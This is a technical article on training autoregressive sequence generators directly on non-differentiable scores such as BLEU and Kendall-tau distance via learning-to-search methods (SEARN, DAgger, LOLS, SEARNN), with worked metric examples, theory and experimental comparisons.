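# Training sequence generators on BLEU, Kendall-tau and other non-differentiable metrics, and whether the gains carry over

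## Sequence generators, maximum likelihood and the scores they are judged by

A sequence generator is a model that produces its output one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. Each choice of token depends on the input and the tokens already produced. Machine translation systems work this way, as do programs that caption images, summarise articles or write code from a description. Developers usually train such a model by raising the probability it gives to a reference sequence, such as a human translation of the input. But to evaluate it, they have the model generate its own output and compare that with the reference, using a score such as BLEU, which counts matching runs of words, or the Kendall-tau distance, which counts pairs of words in the wrong order.

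Training a generator directly on the score it is judged by is difficult when that score is BLEU or the Kendall-tau distance, because neither has a usable gradient, the rate of change that neural network training follows when it adjusts a model's parameters. One way round this is learning to search, which trains each token choice on an estimate of the final score it will lead to. *Cost-Sensitive Training for Autoregressive Models* (Saparina and Osokin, 2019) used this method to train the same generator once on BLEU and once on the Kendall-tau distance, and reported both scores for each version. This design separates the *training metric*, which supplies the training signal, from the *reported metric*, which researchers use to judge the finished model on test data. A model may improve a good deal on its training metric but much less on another metric or in the opinion of human readers. This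 difference, called the *proxy gap*, matters a lot in deciding whether training on a score is worth the extra computation.

### How the model assigns probability and how it writes

Write $x$ for the input and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for an output of $T$ tokens. The chain rule of probability splits the probability of the whole output into one factor per token:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x).$$

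The network computes the factors. At each step it produces a number for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of them all. Every factor depends on all the earlier tokens. *SEARNN* (Leblond, Alayrac and colleagues, 2017) points out that the model therefore makes no independence assumption that would simplify the search for its most probable output.

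Maximum likelihood training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make the reference sequence as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

over the training data, with $y$ now standing for the reference. Every history in this formula comes from the reference. When the fifth token is in training, the model receives the first four reference tokens, whatever it would have written in their place. Practitioners call this teacher forcing, and it is convenient, because the model need not generate anything during training. The gradient is simple too. At step $t$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's number for a token $a$ is the current probability of $a$, minus one if $a$ is the reference token. A training step therefore pushes the reference token up and every other token down, each in proportion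 to the probability it has at that moment.

At test time there is no reference to supply the earlier words. The simplest procedure, greedy decoding, repeatedly appends the most probable next token to the output. This can miss the most probable sequence. Suppose the model gives "the" a probability of 0.6 as the first word and "a" 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after "the" and 0.9 after "a". Greedy decoding picks "the" and ends with a sequence of probability 0.30, while the best sequence starting with "a" has probability 0.36. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a search error. Checking every sequence is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{40}$ outputs of ten words.

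Beam search, the usual compromise, keeps $k$ partial sequences at each step, extends each with every possible token, and retains the $k$ extensions with the highest total probability. According to Ranzato and colleagues, it typically adds one or two BLEU points (on the usual 0 to 100 scale) and makes generation at least $k$ times slower. Saparina and Osokin used greedy decoding in all their experiments.

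### The scores

IBM researchers introduced BLEU in 2002 for machine translation. It rests on n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive tokens. For each $n$ from 1 to 4, the precision $p_n$ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, where each occurrence in the reference can match only once. BLEU is the geometric mean of the four precisions times a brevity penalty:

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1, e^{1 - r/c}\right) \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4},$$

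where $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ that of the reference. Without the penalty, a model could score well by writing only the few words it was sure of. The geometric mean has an awkward consequence, which Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, stress: if any one of the precisions is zero, the whole score is zero. This happens easily with a single sentence and hardly ever with a whole test set, the use for which IBM designed the score.

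The Kendall-tau distance compares two orderings of the same items. It suits word ordering, the task of restoring a shuffled sentence, in which output and reference contain the same tokens. Let $\sigma_i$ be the position in the reference of the token that stands at position $i$ in the output. Saparina and Osokin define the normalised distance as the share of token pairs in the wrong order:

$$K = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathbf{1}[\sigma_i > \sigma_j],$$

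where $n$ is now the number of tokens and the indicator is 1 when the later reference token comes first. A perfect output has distance 0 and a completely reversed one has distance 1. To make sure that the distance was always defined, they blocked every token that would have kept the output from being a permutation of the input.

This literature also uses Kendall's tau as a correlation coefficient. *Meteor Universal* (Denkowski and Lavie, 2014), for example, uses it to measure how well a metric's ranking of competing translations agrees with the ranking by human judges, so higher values are better. The Kendall-tau distance used in word ordering compares orderings of the tokens in one sentence, and lower values are better.

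METEOR starts from an explicit alignment, in which each word of the output matches at most one word of the reference. Banerjee and Lavie allowed matches between identical words, between words with the same stem and between synonyms. From the alignment come precision $P$ (the share of output words with a match) and recall $R$ (the share of reference words with a match). Word order enters through chunks, which are runs of matched words that are adjacent and in the same order in both sentences. In the notation of Denkowski and Lavie, and leaving aside their separate weights for different kinds of word and match, the score with $m$ matched words in $ch$ chunks is

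$$\text{METEOR} = \left(1 - \gamma \left(\frac{ch}{m}\right)^{\beta}\right) \cdot \frac{P R}{\alpha P + (1-\alpha) R}.$$

The original 2005 version corresponds to $\alpha = 0.9$, $\beta = 3$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, which puts most of the weight on recall and caps the penalty for scrambled order at half the score.

The experiments also use several other scores. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the output into the reference. Hamming loss is the number of positions at which the two differ. *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) describes translation edit rate, or TER, which also counts moving a whole phrase as one edit, and divides the number of edits by the length of the reference. The NIST score, from Doddington's *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using N-gram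 Co-Occurrence Statistics* (2002), is a variant of BLEU that uses an arithmetic mean instead of a geometric one, gives rarer n-grams more weight and penalises small differences in length less. ROUGE-2, one of the summarisation scores in Lin's *ROUGE*, is the share of the reference's two-word sequences that the output contains.

A short example shows how far these scores can diverge. Take the reference "the old man sold his boat last spring" and the output "last spring the old man sold his boat". All eight words match. Six of the seven two-word runs in the output occur in the reference, as do four of the six three-word runs and three of the five four-word runs. The lengths are equal, so there is no brevity penalty, and

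$$\text{BLEU} = \left(1 \cdot \tfrac{6}{7} \cdot \tfrac{4}{6} \cdot \tfrac{3}{5}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.765.$$

In this output, "last" and "spring" each come before six words they should follow, so 12 of the 28 word pairs are in the wrong order and the Kendall-tau distance is 0.429. The table compares this output with one in which only "his" and "boat" are swapped.

| | Phrase moved to the front | Two words swapped |
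|---|---|---|
| Output | last spring the old man sold his boat | the old man sold boat his last spring |
| BLEU (higher is better) | 0.765 | 0.442 |
| METEOR, 2005 version (higher is better) | 0.992 | 0.938 |
| ROUGE-2 (higher is better) | 0.857 | 0.571 |
| Kendall-tau distance (lower is better) | 0.429 | 0.036 |
| Edit distance (lower is better) | 4 | 2 |
| Hamming loss (lower is better) | 8 | 2 |
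| TER (lower is better) | 0.125 | 0.125 |

BLEU and the Kendall-tau distance rank the two outputs in opposite orders. Moving a phrase leaves most runs of words intact but reverses the order of many pairs, whereas swapping two neighbouring words reverses only one pair but breaks every run that crosses it. A generator trained on BLEU may therefore learn to make different mistakes from one trained on the Kendall-tau distance.

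In this example BLEU agrees with an English reader, who would accept the moved phrase and reject the swap. Cases where matching words misleads are easy to find. Lin notes that "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score against the reference "police killed the gunman", because each shares only the pair "the gunman" with it. Snover and colleagues give a fluent news sentence that differs in meaning from its 13-word reference only by a missing "American", yet needs four edits to match it, a TER of 31%.

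Researchers still rely on these scores because they tend to track human ratings when whole systems are compared. Banerjee and Lavie found that, across seven Chinese-to-English systems, the correlation with human judgement was 0.817 for BLEU and 0.964 for METEOR. These correlations may not hold once developers train a model to raise the score.

### Two complaints against maximum likelihood

Ranzato and colleagues called the mismatch between training on reference histories and generating from the model's own histories exposure bias. If a model has written "the old man sold boat", it must continue from a history it never saw in maximum likelihood training, so training has not directly shaped its next choice. A poor choice makes the history even stranger, and errors can accumulate.

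An obvious remedy is to feed the model some of its own predictions during training. Scheduled sampling does this with a probability that grows as training proceeds, but the target is always the next reference token, whatever tokens came before. Ranzato and colleagues, who call the method "data as demonstrator", show that this can teach the model to make mistakes. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has produced "I took a walk", the fifth target is still "walk", so training pushes the model towards "I took a walk walk".

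In their experiments, the method raised BLEU from 17.74 to 20.12 in German-English translation and from 27.8 to 28.16 in image captioning, but lowered ROUGE-2 from 13.01 to 12.18 in summarisation. These results are only indirect evidence of how much harm exposure bias does, since the unsuitable targets may have cancelled part of the benefit. They do suggest that a model in an unfamiliar position needs a target that fits that position, and finding one requires some measure of how good each continuation would be.

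Wiseman and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning as Beam-Search Optimization*, raise a related concern, label bias. The probabilities at each step must sum to one, so the continuations of a wrong history receive as much total probability as those of the right one. This is a property of the model, so training on different histories does not remove it.

The other complaint is that training uses a word-level loss, while the scores that matter apply to whole sequences. Wiseman and Rush call this the loss-evaluation mismatch, and Ranzato and colleagues describe it in much the same way. Leblond and colleagues object that this is not quite right, because the maximum likelihood loss is already a sequence-level loss. By the chain rule, the token losses sum to the negative logarithm of the probability of the entire reference. Leblond and colleagues do allow that the loss is local if the network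 in practice retains only the last few tokens, since its predictions then do not really depend on the full history.

Leblond and colleagues object that maximum likelihood treats a near miss the same as a complete failure, because the loss depends only on the probability of the reference. For example, two models might both give the reference "the old man sold his boat last spring" a probability of 0.3. The first puts the remaining 0.7 on "last spring the old man sold his boat", and the second puts it on "boat spring his the last sold man old". Both have a loss of about 1.20, but the first model's most probable output has a BLEU of 0.765 and the second's has a BLEU of zero. At each step, training also pushes down a good synonym and a nonsensical word equally if they have the same probability. Maximum likelihood training is therefore the same whether the developer cares about BLEU, edit distance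 or word order.

A model that perfectly matched the true distribution of references would assign no probability to nonsense, but Saparina and Osokin say that learning the full distribution takes enormous, diverse datasets and heuristic prediction methods. They suggest that learning to predict well under the target score might need less data.

### Why the scores give no gradient

Gradient-based training needs a loss that changes a little when the parameters change a little. The likelihood meets this condition because probabilities vary smoothly with the parameters. BLEU and the Kendall-tau distance are computed from finished tokens, which the parameters affect only by changing which token is most probable.

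Suppose that after "the old man sold" the model gives "his" a probability of 0.52 and "boat" 0.48, and that it would get everything else right. Greedy decoding picks "his", the output matches the reference, and BLEU is 1. If the probability of "his" falls to 0.51, the likelihood loss for that token rises from 0.654 to 0.673, which gives training a gradient to follow, but the output and BLEU stay the same. At 0.49 the loss rises only slightly more, to 0.713, but greedy decoding now picks "boat". If the model continues with "his last spring", BLEU drops from 1 to 0.442 and the Kendall-tau distance jumps from 0 to 0.036. As a function of the parameters, each score is constant except where a change in the output makes it jump. Its derivative is zero where the score is constant and undefined at the jumps, so it gives training no direction. Beam search has the same problem because it also ends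 in a discrete choice.

Ranzato and colleagues also point out that, for a metric like BLEU, finding the highest-scoring continuation of a partial sequence requires a combinatorial search. This makes it hard to train a model to produce that continuation, even though doing so wouldn't require the metric's gradient. Learning-to-search methods make the problem manageable by trying candidate tokens, completing the sequence after each one and comparing the resulting scores.

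## How learning to search turns a score into a training signal

Learning to search gives each candidate token a *cost*, which is the loss of the completed sequence that the token leads to. Training compares the costs of several candidates at the same position and makes the tokens with lower costs more probable there.

Much of the vocabulary comes from robotics and reinforcement learning. A *policy* is a rule for choosing the next token from the current partial sequence. The *roll-in* is the partial sequence before the choice being trained, and the *roll-out* is the completion after a candidate token. A roll-in or roll-out is called *learned* if the model produces it. A *reference policy* can also produce either one. It uses the correct answer to complete a partial sequence as well as it can under the training metric, so it is available only in training.

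In a word-ordering example, the correct order is 1 2 3 4 5 and the model has produced 1 3, so the candidates for the next token are 2, 4 and 5. After each candidate, a reference policy adds the missing tokens in their correct order. Saparina and Osokin proved that this completion minimizes the Kendall-tau distance. Five tokens make ten pairs, so each pair in the wrong order adds 0.1 to the distance.

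| Candidate | Completed sequence | Pairs in the wrong order | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 3 2 4 5 | 3 before 2 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1 3 4 2 5 | 3 before 2, 4 before 2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1 3 5 2 4 | 3 before 2, 5 before 2, 5 before 4 | 0.3 |

The model has already put 3 before 2, so the lowest cost it can now get is 0.1, by writing 2. Scheduled sampling would set the third reference token, 3, as the target, even though the model has already used it. The costs also differ among the wrong answers, with a higher cost for 5 than for 4.

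These costs depend on which policy completes the sequence. Suppose the model completes it, and writes 5 before 4 whenever both remain. The candidate 2 then leads to 1 3 2 5 4, which has a cost of 0.2, while the costs of 4 and 5 stay at 0.2 and 0.3. Writing 2 no longer has any advantage over writing 4, because the model would then put 5 before 4. Much of the research on learning to search concerns this choice of roll-out policy and the matching choice of roll-in policy.

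### SEARN, DAgger and AggreVaTe

*Search-based Structured Prediction* (Daumé, Langford and Marcu, 2009) introduced SEARN, the first of these algorithms. Earlier methods for predicting sequences and trees mostly needed a loss that split into local parts, or an efficient way to find the highest-scoring output. SEARN instead needs a loss that a program can compute on finished outputs, and a good reference policy to start from. It turns the problem into cost-sensitive classification, where each wrong answer has its own penalty.

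SEARN starts with the reference policy as its current policy. In each round, it runs the current policy on every training example and tries every possible choice at each position. For each choice, it completes the output with the current policy and records how much the loss exceeds that of the best choice at that position. SEARN then trains a new classifier on these differences and mixes it into the policy. At each decision, the updated policy uses the new classifier with probability $\beta$ and the old policy otherwise. The reference policy's share shrinks each round, and SEARN removes the remainder at the end.

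Each round makes the policy a little worse, since it hands some decisions from a policy that sees the answer to one that does not. Daumé and colleagues proved a limit on the total damage. For outputs of $T$ tokens, with $\beta = 1/T^3$ and $2T^3 \ln T$ rounds, the final policy $h$ satisfies

$$L(h) \le L(\pi) + 2T \ln T \cdot \ell_{\text{avg}} + \frac{(1 + \ln T)\, c_{\max}}{T},$$

where $L(\pi)$ is the loss of the reference policy, $\ell_{\text{avg}}$ the average cost-sensitive loss of the classifiers and $c_{\max}$ the expected loss of the worst possible output. Classifiers that do well on the single choices therefore add up to a policy that does nearly as well as the reference. The theorem calls for about 4,600 rounds even for outputs of ten tokens. Daumé and colleagues describe these settings as pessimistic, and in practice they chose $\beta$ and the stopping point on held-out data.

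SEARN's roll-in comes from the current policy, so the classifiers increasingly learn from histories that contain mistakes. To show why this matters, Daumé and colleagues cite a result by Matti Kääriäinen about sequences of two symbols in which each symbol depends on the one before. If a classifier has an error rate of $\epsilon$ when it sees correct histories, its expected number of mistakes when it sees its own is

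$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1 - (1 - 2\epsilon)^{t}}{2},$$

where each term is the probability that the symbol at position $t$ is wrong. With an error rate of 1% and 100 symbols, that comes to about 29 mistakes instead of one. A single mistake can reverse every later symbol until a second mistake happens to set them right.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, kept the idea of learning from the model's own histories but dropped the random mixture of policies, which can make a system switch between better and worse ones. Their algorithm, DAgger (dataset aggregation), runs the current policy and has an expert label every position it reaches with the correct choice. It adds these labels to a growing dataset and trains one deterministic policy on all of it, without roll-outs. Training only on the expert's histories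 can add up to $T^2\epsilon$ to the total loss. For DAgger the corresponding term is $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong choice can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. This term grows only linearly with length if the expert can recover quickly, because $u$ is then small, but if one wrong choice ruins everything that follows, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and DAgger loses its advantage.

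Language model developers now use a similar procedure called on-policy distillation. As *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes it, a student model generates its own output, and at every prefix of that output, training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards those of a teacher model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with the more common method of training on text the teacher wrote, after which the student must continue its own, possibly flawed, sequences.

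DAgger learns from the expert's choices but uses no information about how bad the other choices are. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, illustrate the problem with a car near the edge of a cliff. If the expert drives straight once the car is over the edge, an algorithm that minimizes disagreements with the expert might learn to drive off, because the expert is easy to imitate from then on. Their algorithm, AggreVaTe, lets the learner drive until a random moment, tries an action, hands control to the expert for the rest of the trip and records the total cost. In the terms used for sequence generators, this is a learned roll-in with a reference roll-out. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) shows that DAgger is the special case of AggreVaTe in which the cost of an action is its distance from the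 expert's action. *Deeply AggreVaTeD* (2017) added gradient updates that suit neural networks.

SEARN used costs before AggreVaTe did, but it estimated them by rolling out the current policy. Ross and Bagnell considered this impractical for imitation learning and said that people who applied SEARN usually used the expert's costs instead.

Costs measured by having an expert finish the task can be far too optimistic, as Ross and Bagnell concede. Suppose a short road runs between two cliffs and a long road is safe. The expert can drive the short road easily, so it is assigned a low cost, and a learner that cannot steer well enough will take it and fall. A reference policy for text has the same advantage over the model because it has access to the answer, so it may successfully complete an opening from which the model would never recover.

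### What LOLS showed about roll-in and roll-out

The guarantees for SEARN, DAgger and AggreVaTe all compare the trained policy with the reference policy, so they are weak when the reference is poor. This is a practical problem for a score like BLEU, because finding the best completion usually takes too much computation. *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) introduced LOLS (locally optimal learning to search) for this case. LOLS uses the learned policy for roll-in. For each roll-out, it picks the reference policy with probability $\beta$ and the current model otherwise, then uses that policy to complete the whole sequence, whereas SEARN draws a new policy at every decision. LOLS also updates the model after each training example, while SEARN trains a new classifier on the full dataset in every round.

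To justify the learned roll-in, Chang and colleagues constructed a problem with two choices in a row. The reference policy always takes *a* first, so a reference roll-in never enters the branch behind *b*, and the model never trains on the second choice there. Training still tries *b* as a candidate, but if the reference policy then completes the sequence, it chooses correctly in that branch and *b* appears to have zero cost. The model can therefore learn to take *b* and then get the untrained second choice wrong half the time, even though its training costs were perfect. Letting the model do the roll-outs does not solve the problem, because a roll-out passes through the branch without training the choice inside it. With a learned roll-in, the model enters the branch as soon as it starts to prefer *b*, and trains there.

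More recent theory has qualified the case against reference histories. According to *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), maximum likelihood training on an expert's histories can avoid any growth of error with length, provided the total payoff is on a fixed scale and the class of models is not too complex. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that this depends on the model being able to represent the true distribution. When it cannot, errors may grow with length even if the class contains a good model. They also prove that no objective that sums a loss per token can fully avoid this growth, even when the algorithm learns from the model's own histories, so a learned roll-in is at best a partial remedy. But their theorems concern how closely a model matches the distribution of reference sequences, so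 they do not directly cover training on costs.

A numerical example, modelled on the one in the LOLS paper, illustrates the problem with a reference roll-out. The output has two tokens, first *a* or *b* and then *c* or *d*. The model cannot distinguish the positions after *a* and *b*, so it chooses the same second token in both.

| Output | Loss |
|---|---|
| *a c* | 1.0 |
| *a d* | 0.9 |
| *b c* | 1.1 |
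| *b d* | 0 |

A poor reference policy always finishes with *c*. Its roll-outs give a cost of 1.0 for starting with *a* and 1.1 for starting with *b*, so the model learns to start with *a*. It then learns to continue with *d*, for a loss of 0.9. Changing only the first token to *b* would have reduced the loss to zero, and a roll-out by the model would have shown this because the model finishes with *d*. Chang and colleagues call a policy locally optimal if no change to a single decision improves it, and they prove that reference roll-outs can leave a policy arbitrarily far from local optimality.

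Using the model for both roll-in and roll-out avoids this trap but throws away what the reference policy knows. The task then becomes ordinary reinforcement learning, which is much harder. LOLS mixes the two kinds of roll-out, and its main theorem (Theorem 3 in the paper) states what the mixture achieves:

$$\beta\,\big(J(\bar\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{ref}})\big) + (1-\beta)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(J(\bar\pi) - \min_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q^{\bar\pi}(s_t, \pi)\big]\Big) \le T\,\delta_N.$$

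Here $J$ is the expected loss of a policy, $\pi^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, and $\bar\pi$ is the average of the policies that LOLS produces over $N$ training examples. $Q^{\bar\pi}(s_t, \pi)$ is the expected loss when $\pi$ makes the decision at position $t$ and $\bar\pi$ makes all the others. The left side adds the model's excess loss over the reference policy to its excess loss over versions of itself with one decision changed. $\delta_N$ measures how much more loss the model's choices in training led to than the lowest-loss choices available.

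If $\delta_N$ is small, the model may be about as good as the reference policy and nearly locally optimal. Or it may be much better than the reference, in which case the first part of the sum is negative and changing single decisions might still improve the model. Either result is useful to a developer who has only a crude reference policy. At $\beta = 1$, the algorithm is almost the same as AggreVaTe, and the theorem does not guarantee local optimality.

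Reaching a local optimum can take extremely long. Chang and colleagues consider policies that consist of $T$ yes-or-no decisions, written as strings of zeros and ones. Their algorithm knows the exact loss of every policy and always moves to the best one that differs in a single digit. With three decisions, the losses can force it along the path 000, 001, 011, 111, 110, visiting five of the eight policies before it stops. Finding the longest path of this kind is known as the snake-in-the-box problem, and the length of that path grows in proportion to $2^T$. The same bound applies to LOLS, which only has estimates of the losses. The construction relies on a contrived loss and does not work for Hamming loss, for example, but it rules out a general guarantee of fast progress from a bad starting point without further assumptions.

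The experiments were more encouraging. In dependency parsing, a program finds each word's parent, the word it grammatically depends on. The parser read the sentence from left to right and built the tree by repeatedly choosing one of three actions. Chang and colleagues trained it with three reference policies. The optimal one always led to the best tree still reachable, the suboptimal one made the right choice when it was obvious and an arbitrary one otherwise, and the bad one always chose arbitrarily. Mixed roll-outs used $\beta = 0.5$. The scores are the percentage of words that the parser attached to the correct parent.

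| Reference policy | Roll-in | Reference roll-out | Mixed roll-out | Learned roll-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Reference | 87.2 | 89.7 | 88.2 |
| Optimal | Learned | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Suboptimal | Reference | 83.3 | 87.2 | 81.6 |
| Suboptimal | Learned | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Bad | Reference | 68.7 | 65.4 | 66.7 |
| Bad | Learned | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

With a learned roll-in, replacing the optimal reference with the bad one lowered the score from 90.7 to 75.8 when all roll-outs used the reference, but only from 90.5 to 89.4 when the roll-outs were mixed. Mixing therefore protects against a bad reference and lowers the score by only 0.2 points when the reference is optimal. SEARN scored 84.0, 81.1 and 63.4 with the optimal, suboptimal and bad references, below LOLS each time.

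Chang and colleagues conclude that a reference roll-in is always bad. Their parsing results mostly support this, but with the optimal reference and learned roll-outs, the reference roll-in did better, at 88.2 against 86.9. The choice of roll-in hardly mattered in part-of-speech tagging, where copying the correct tag is always optimal. Reference roll-outs gave 95.6% accuracy on that task, against 94.1% for the others. In a classification task with a bad reference, switching from a reference to a learned roll-in cut the average cost from 1.670 to 0.266, even with reference roll-outs.

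Mixing has its own weakness, because the two kinds of roll-out can favour different tokens. Suppose one token costs 0 when the reference policy completes the sequence and 1 when the model does, and another token has the opposite costs. Averaged over the two kinds of roll-out, both tokens cost 0.5. The theorem compares this with the average of the two best costs, which is 0, so $\delta_N$ stays at 0.5 however much data there is. *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM*, from a different group (Chang, Brantley and colleagues, 2023), avoids the conflict by using one kind of roll-out after the other. A fixed language model completes the sequences in the first part of training, and the model being trained completes them in the second. On a task of writing a sentence from given words, this scored 16.96 on CIDEr-D, a word-matching metric, against 16.91 for the paper's version of LOLS. Each figure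 has a standard deviation of about 0.2, so fixing the theoretical flaw made no visible difference there.

### One SEARNN update

The classifiers in this earlier work mostly used hand-designed features. Leblond and colleagues adapted the method to recurrent neural networks, which learn their own features, and called the result SEARNN. The network both generates the sequence and serves as the classifier that learns from the costs.

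1. Take a small batch of inputs with their references. For each input, build a sequence with the roll-in policy and store the network's internal state at every position.
2. At a given position, feed in a candidate token as if the model had chosen it.
3. Complete the sequence with the roll-out policy. If the model does this, it uses the same decoding method as at test time, such as greedy decoding.
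4. Compare the completed sequence with the reference under the training metric. The result is the candidate's cost.
5. Repeat this for the other candidates and positions, compute a loss at each position from its list of costs, add up the losses and take a single gradient step.

SEARNN follows LOLS in computing new costs on a new batch for each update, whereas SEARN trains a classifier to completion on each set of costs. SEARNN can also start from random parameters, while methods that score whole sampled outputs usually need a model already trained with maximum likelihood.

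The training metric is used only in step 4, to compute the costs. The gradient step treats these costs as constants, just as maximum likelihood training treats the reference tokens. In the word-ordering example, tokens 2, 4 and 5 have costs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The simplest loss that SEARNN can use takes the token with the lowest cost as the target. If the model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the gradient with respect to their logits is $-0.7$, $0.5$ and $0.2$, so training raises the logit of token 2 and lowers the other two. This calculation doesn't need the derivative of the Kendall-tau distance, so BLEU or any other score that a program can compute on a finished sequence would also work.

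Because the costs are held fixed, the gradient omits part of the effect of changing the parameters. A change alters the probabilities at the position being trained, but it also alters which prefixes the model generates and how it completes them, and therefore the costs. In the earlier variation on the example, 2 had a cost of 0.2 because the model tended to write 5 before 4. Correcting that tendency would lower the cost of 2, but the gradient at this position does not account for this. Training at the later positions, where the model chooses between 4 and 5, can still correct it, and the next round of roll-outs will then show the lower cost. With a reference roll-out, the costs after a given prefix do not depend on the parameters, so the gradient omits only the effect on the prefixes.

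Leblond and colleagues say the gradient is unbiased if we treat each update as having its own loss, but only approximate if we want one loss to cover the whole procedure. They leave open whether anyone could pass gradients back through the roll-ins and roll-outs.

On handwriting recognition and spelling correction, they found that a learned roll-in with a mixed roll-out worked best, as the analysis of LOLS would suggest. On German-English translation the learned roll-in performed poorly, and they went back to a reference roll-in. They offer several possible reasons, including that their reference policy for BLEU was only a heuristic and may not have given useful costs after a bad prefix, and that learning from the model's own prefixes may be a harder optimisation problem. The theory does not cover the second possibility. It guarantees that good performance on the single choices carries over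 to whole sequences, but not that those choices are easy to learn, so a combination with a better guarantee can give a worse model.

Saparina and Osokin mixed the reference policy and the model with equal probability in both roll-in and roll-out. For word ordering, they chose the policy once for the whole prefix, while for translation and code generation they chose again at each token of the prefix. Their models therefore trained partly on prefixes they had generated themselves, unlike the maximum likelihood models used for comparison.

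### The price in computation

The number of roll-outs needed to try every token at every position is the vocabulary size times the sequence length. For spelling correction, with 43 symbols and up to ten positions, this means up to 430 roll-outs per example. The translation experiment had an English vocabulary of 22,822 words, so a 20-word sentence would need 456,440 roll-outs, or about 4.3 million token predictions, whereas maximum likelihood training needs 20. The roll-outs can run in parallel and don't require the memory that gradients do, but this is still far too much computation. The computation also grows with the square of the length, since longer sequences have more positions and longer roll-outs.

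SEARNN keeps the computation manageable by trying only a sample of tokens at each position. Leblond and colleagues compared several ways to choose the sample: drawing tokens uniformly at random, drawing them from the model's current probabilities, drawing them from those probabilities with a boost for improbable tokens, and taking the tokens the model ranks highest. They always included the reference token, and they computed the model's probabilities over the sampled tokens alone so that training would not lower the probability of tokens it had not tried.

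With five tokens per position, the sampled version kept most or all of the improvement over maximum likelihood on handwriting and spelling, and choosing the highest-ranked tokens made training five times faster. The best sampling method depended on the loss. The translation experiments used 25 tokens per position: the 15 that the model ranked highest and 10 from nearby positions in the reference, because translation models often skip or repeat words. A 20-word sentence then needs 500 roll-outs. Sampling can miss a good token that the model ranks low and that does not occur nearby in the reference.

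Word ordering takes much less computation, because only the tokens still missing from the output are candidates. Saparina and Osokin tried all of them at each step, which for a 20-word sentence takes $20 + 19 + \dots + 1 = 210$ roll-outs. For translation and code generation, they used the same 25-token scheme as Leblond and colleagues.

Roll-outs from partial sequences have since returned in the training of large language models. Reinforcement learning for these models often relies on a second network that predicts the final reward from an unfinished answer. *VinePPO* (2024) reports that these predictions are poor in mathematical reasoning, and replaces them with the average reward of several continuations that the model generates from the same point. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) estimates the extra work as $K$ continuations per position, where $K$ is the number averaged. This work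 does not grow with the size of the vocabulary, because VinePPO evaluates only the tokens the model generated, not the alternatives.

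## Completing a partial sequence well under each metric

A token's cost is the loss of a complete sequence, most of which the roll-out policy generates. If the policy completes every prefix as well as possible, two tokens' costs differ only by the loss that no later choice can undo. If it completes some prefixes badly, the costs also include its mistakes. Daumé and colleagues define the ideal reference policy as the one that picks the token with the lowest final loss, assuming every later choice is also optimal. They add that this policy is truly optimal only when the input determines the correct output. A German sentence, for example, has many good English translations, but the policy steers every prefix towards the one in the training data.

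The ideal policy is harder to compute for some metrics than for others. Suppose the reference is "the old man sold his boat last spring" and the model has skipped a word and written "the man". The table gives scores for six ways to finish the sentence. BLEU-1 counts only single words and keeps the brevity penalty. METEOR uses the parameters that Saparina and Osokin chose for translation ($\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 0.5$). The Kendall-tau distance is defined only when the output uses each word exactly once.

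| Continuation after "the man" | Edit distance | BLEU-1 | BLEU | METEOR | Kendall-tau distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the old man sold his boat last spring | 2 | 0.800 | 0.760 | 0.882 | – |
| old man sold his boat last spring | 1 | 0.889 | 0.751 | 0.912 | – |
| man sold his boat last spring | 1 | 0.875 | 0.707 | 0.839 | – |
| sold his boat last spring | 1 | 0.867 | 0.729 | 0.895 | – |
| old sold his boat last spring | 2 | 1.000 | 0.581 | 0.875 | 0.036 |
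| sold his boat last spring old | 2 | 1.000 | 0.731 | 0.930 | 0.214 |

BLEU, METEOR and the Kendall-tau distance each favour a different continuation, and edit distance is indifferent between three.

### Where copying is enough

Under Hamming loss, a choice affects only its own position, so the best policy copies the reference token at that position. In the example, it writes "man" again in third place, leaving one of eight positions wrong. Writing "sold" there instead would shift the rest of the sentence and make seven positions wrong.

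Even a bad roll-out policy does no harm under this loss. Chang and colleagues note that in part-of-speech tagging, a fixed policy adds the same loss after every candidate, so the differences between the candidates' costs stay correct.

Copying the correct output with one small correction also works for some scores that cannot be computed position by position. In named entity recognition, a program labels each word as beginning a name of some type, continuing one, or lying outside any name. The usual score is $F_1$, which combines precision and recall over complete names. Daumé and colleagues copy the correct label unless it continues a name that the model never began, in which case they write "outside". If the model has begun a name of the wrong type, continuing that name is as good as writing "outside". They always break such ties the same way to reduce noise in training.

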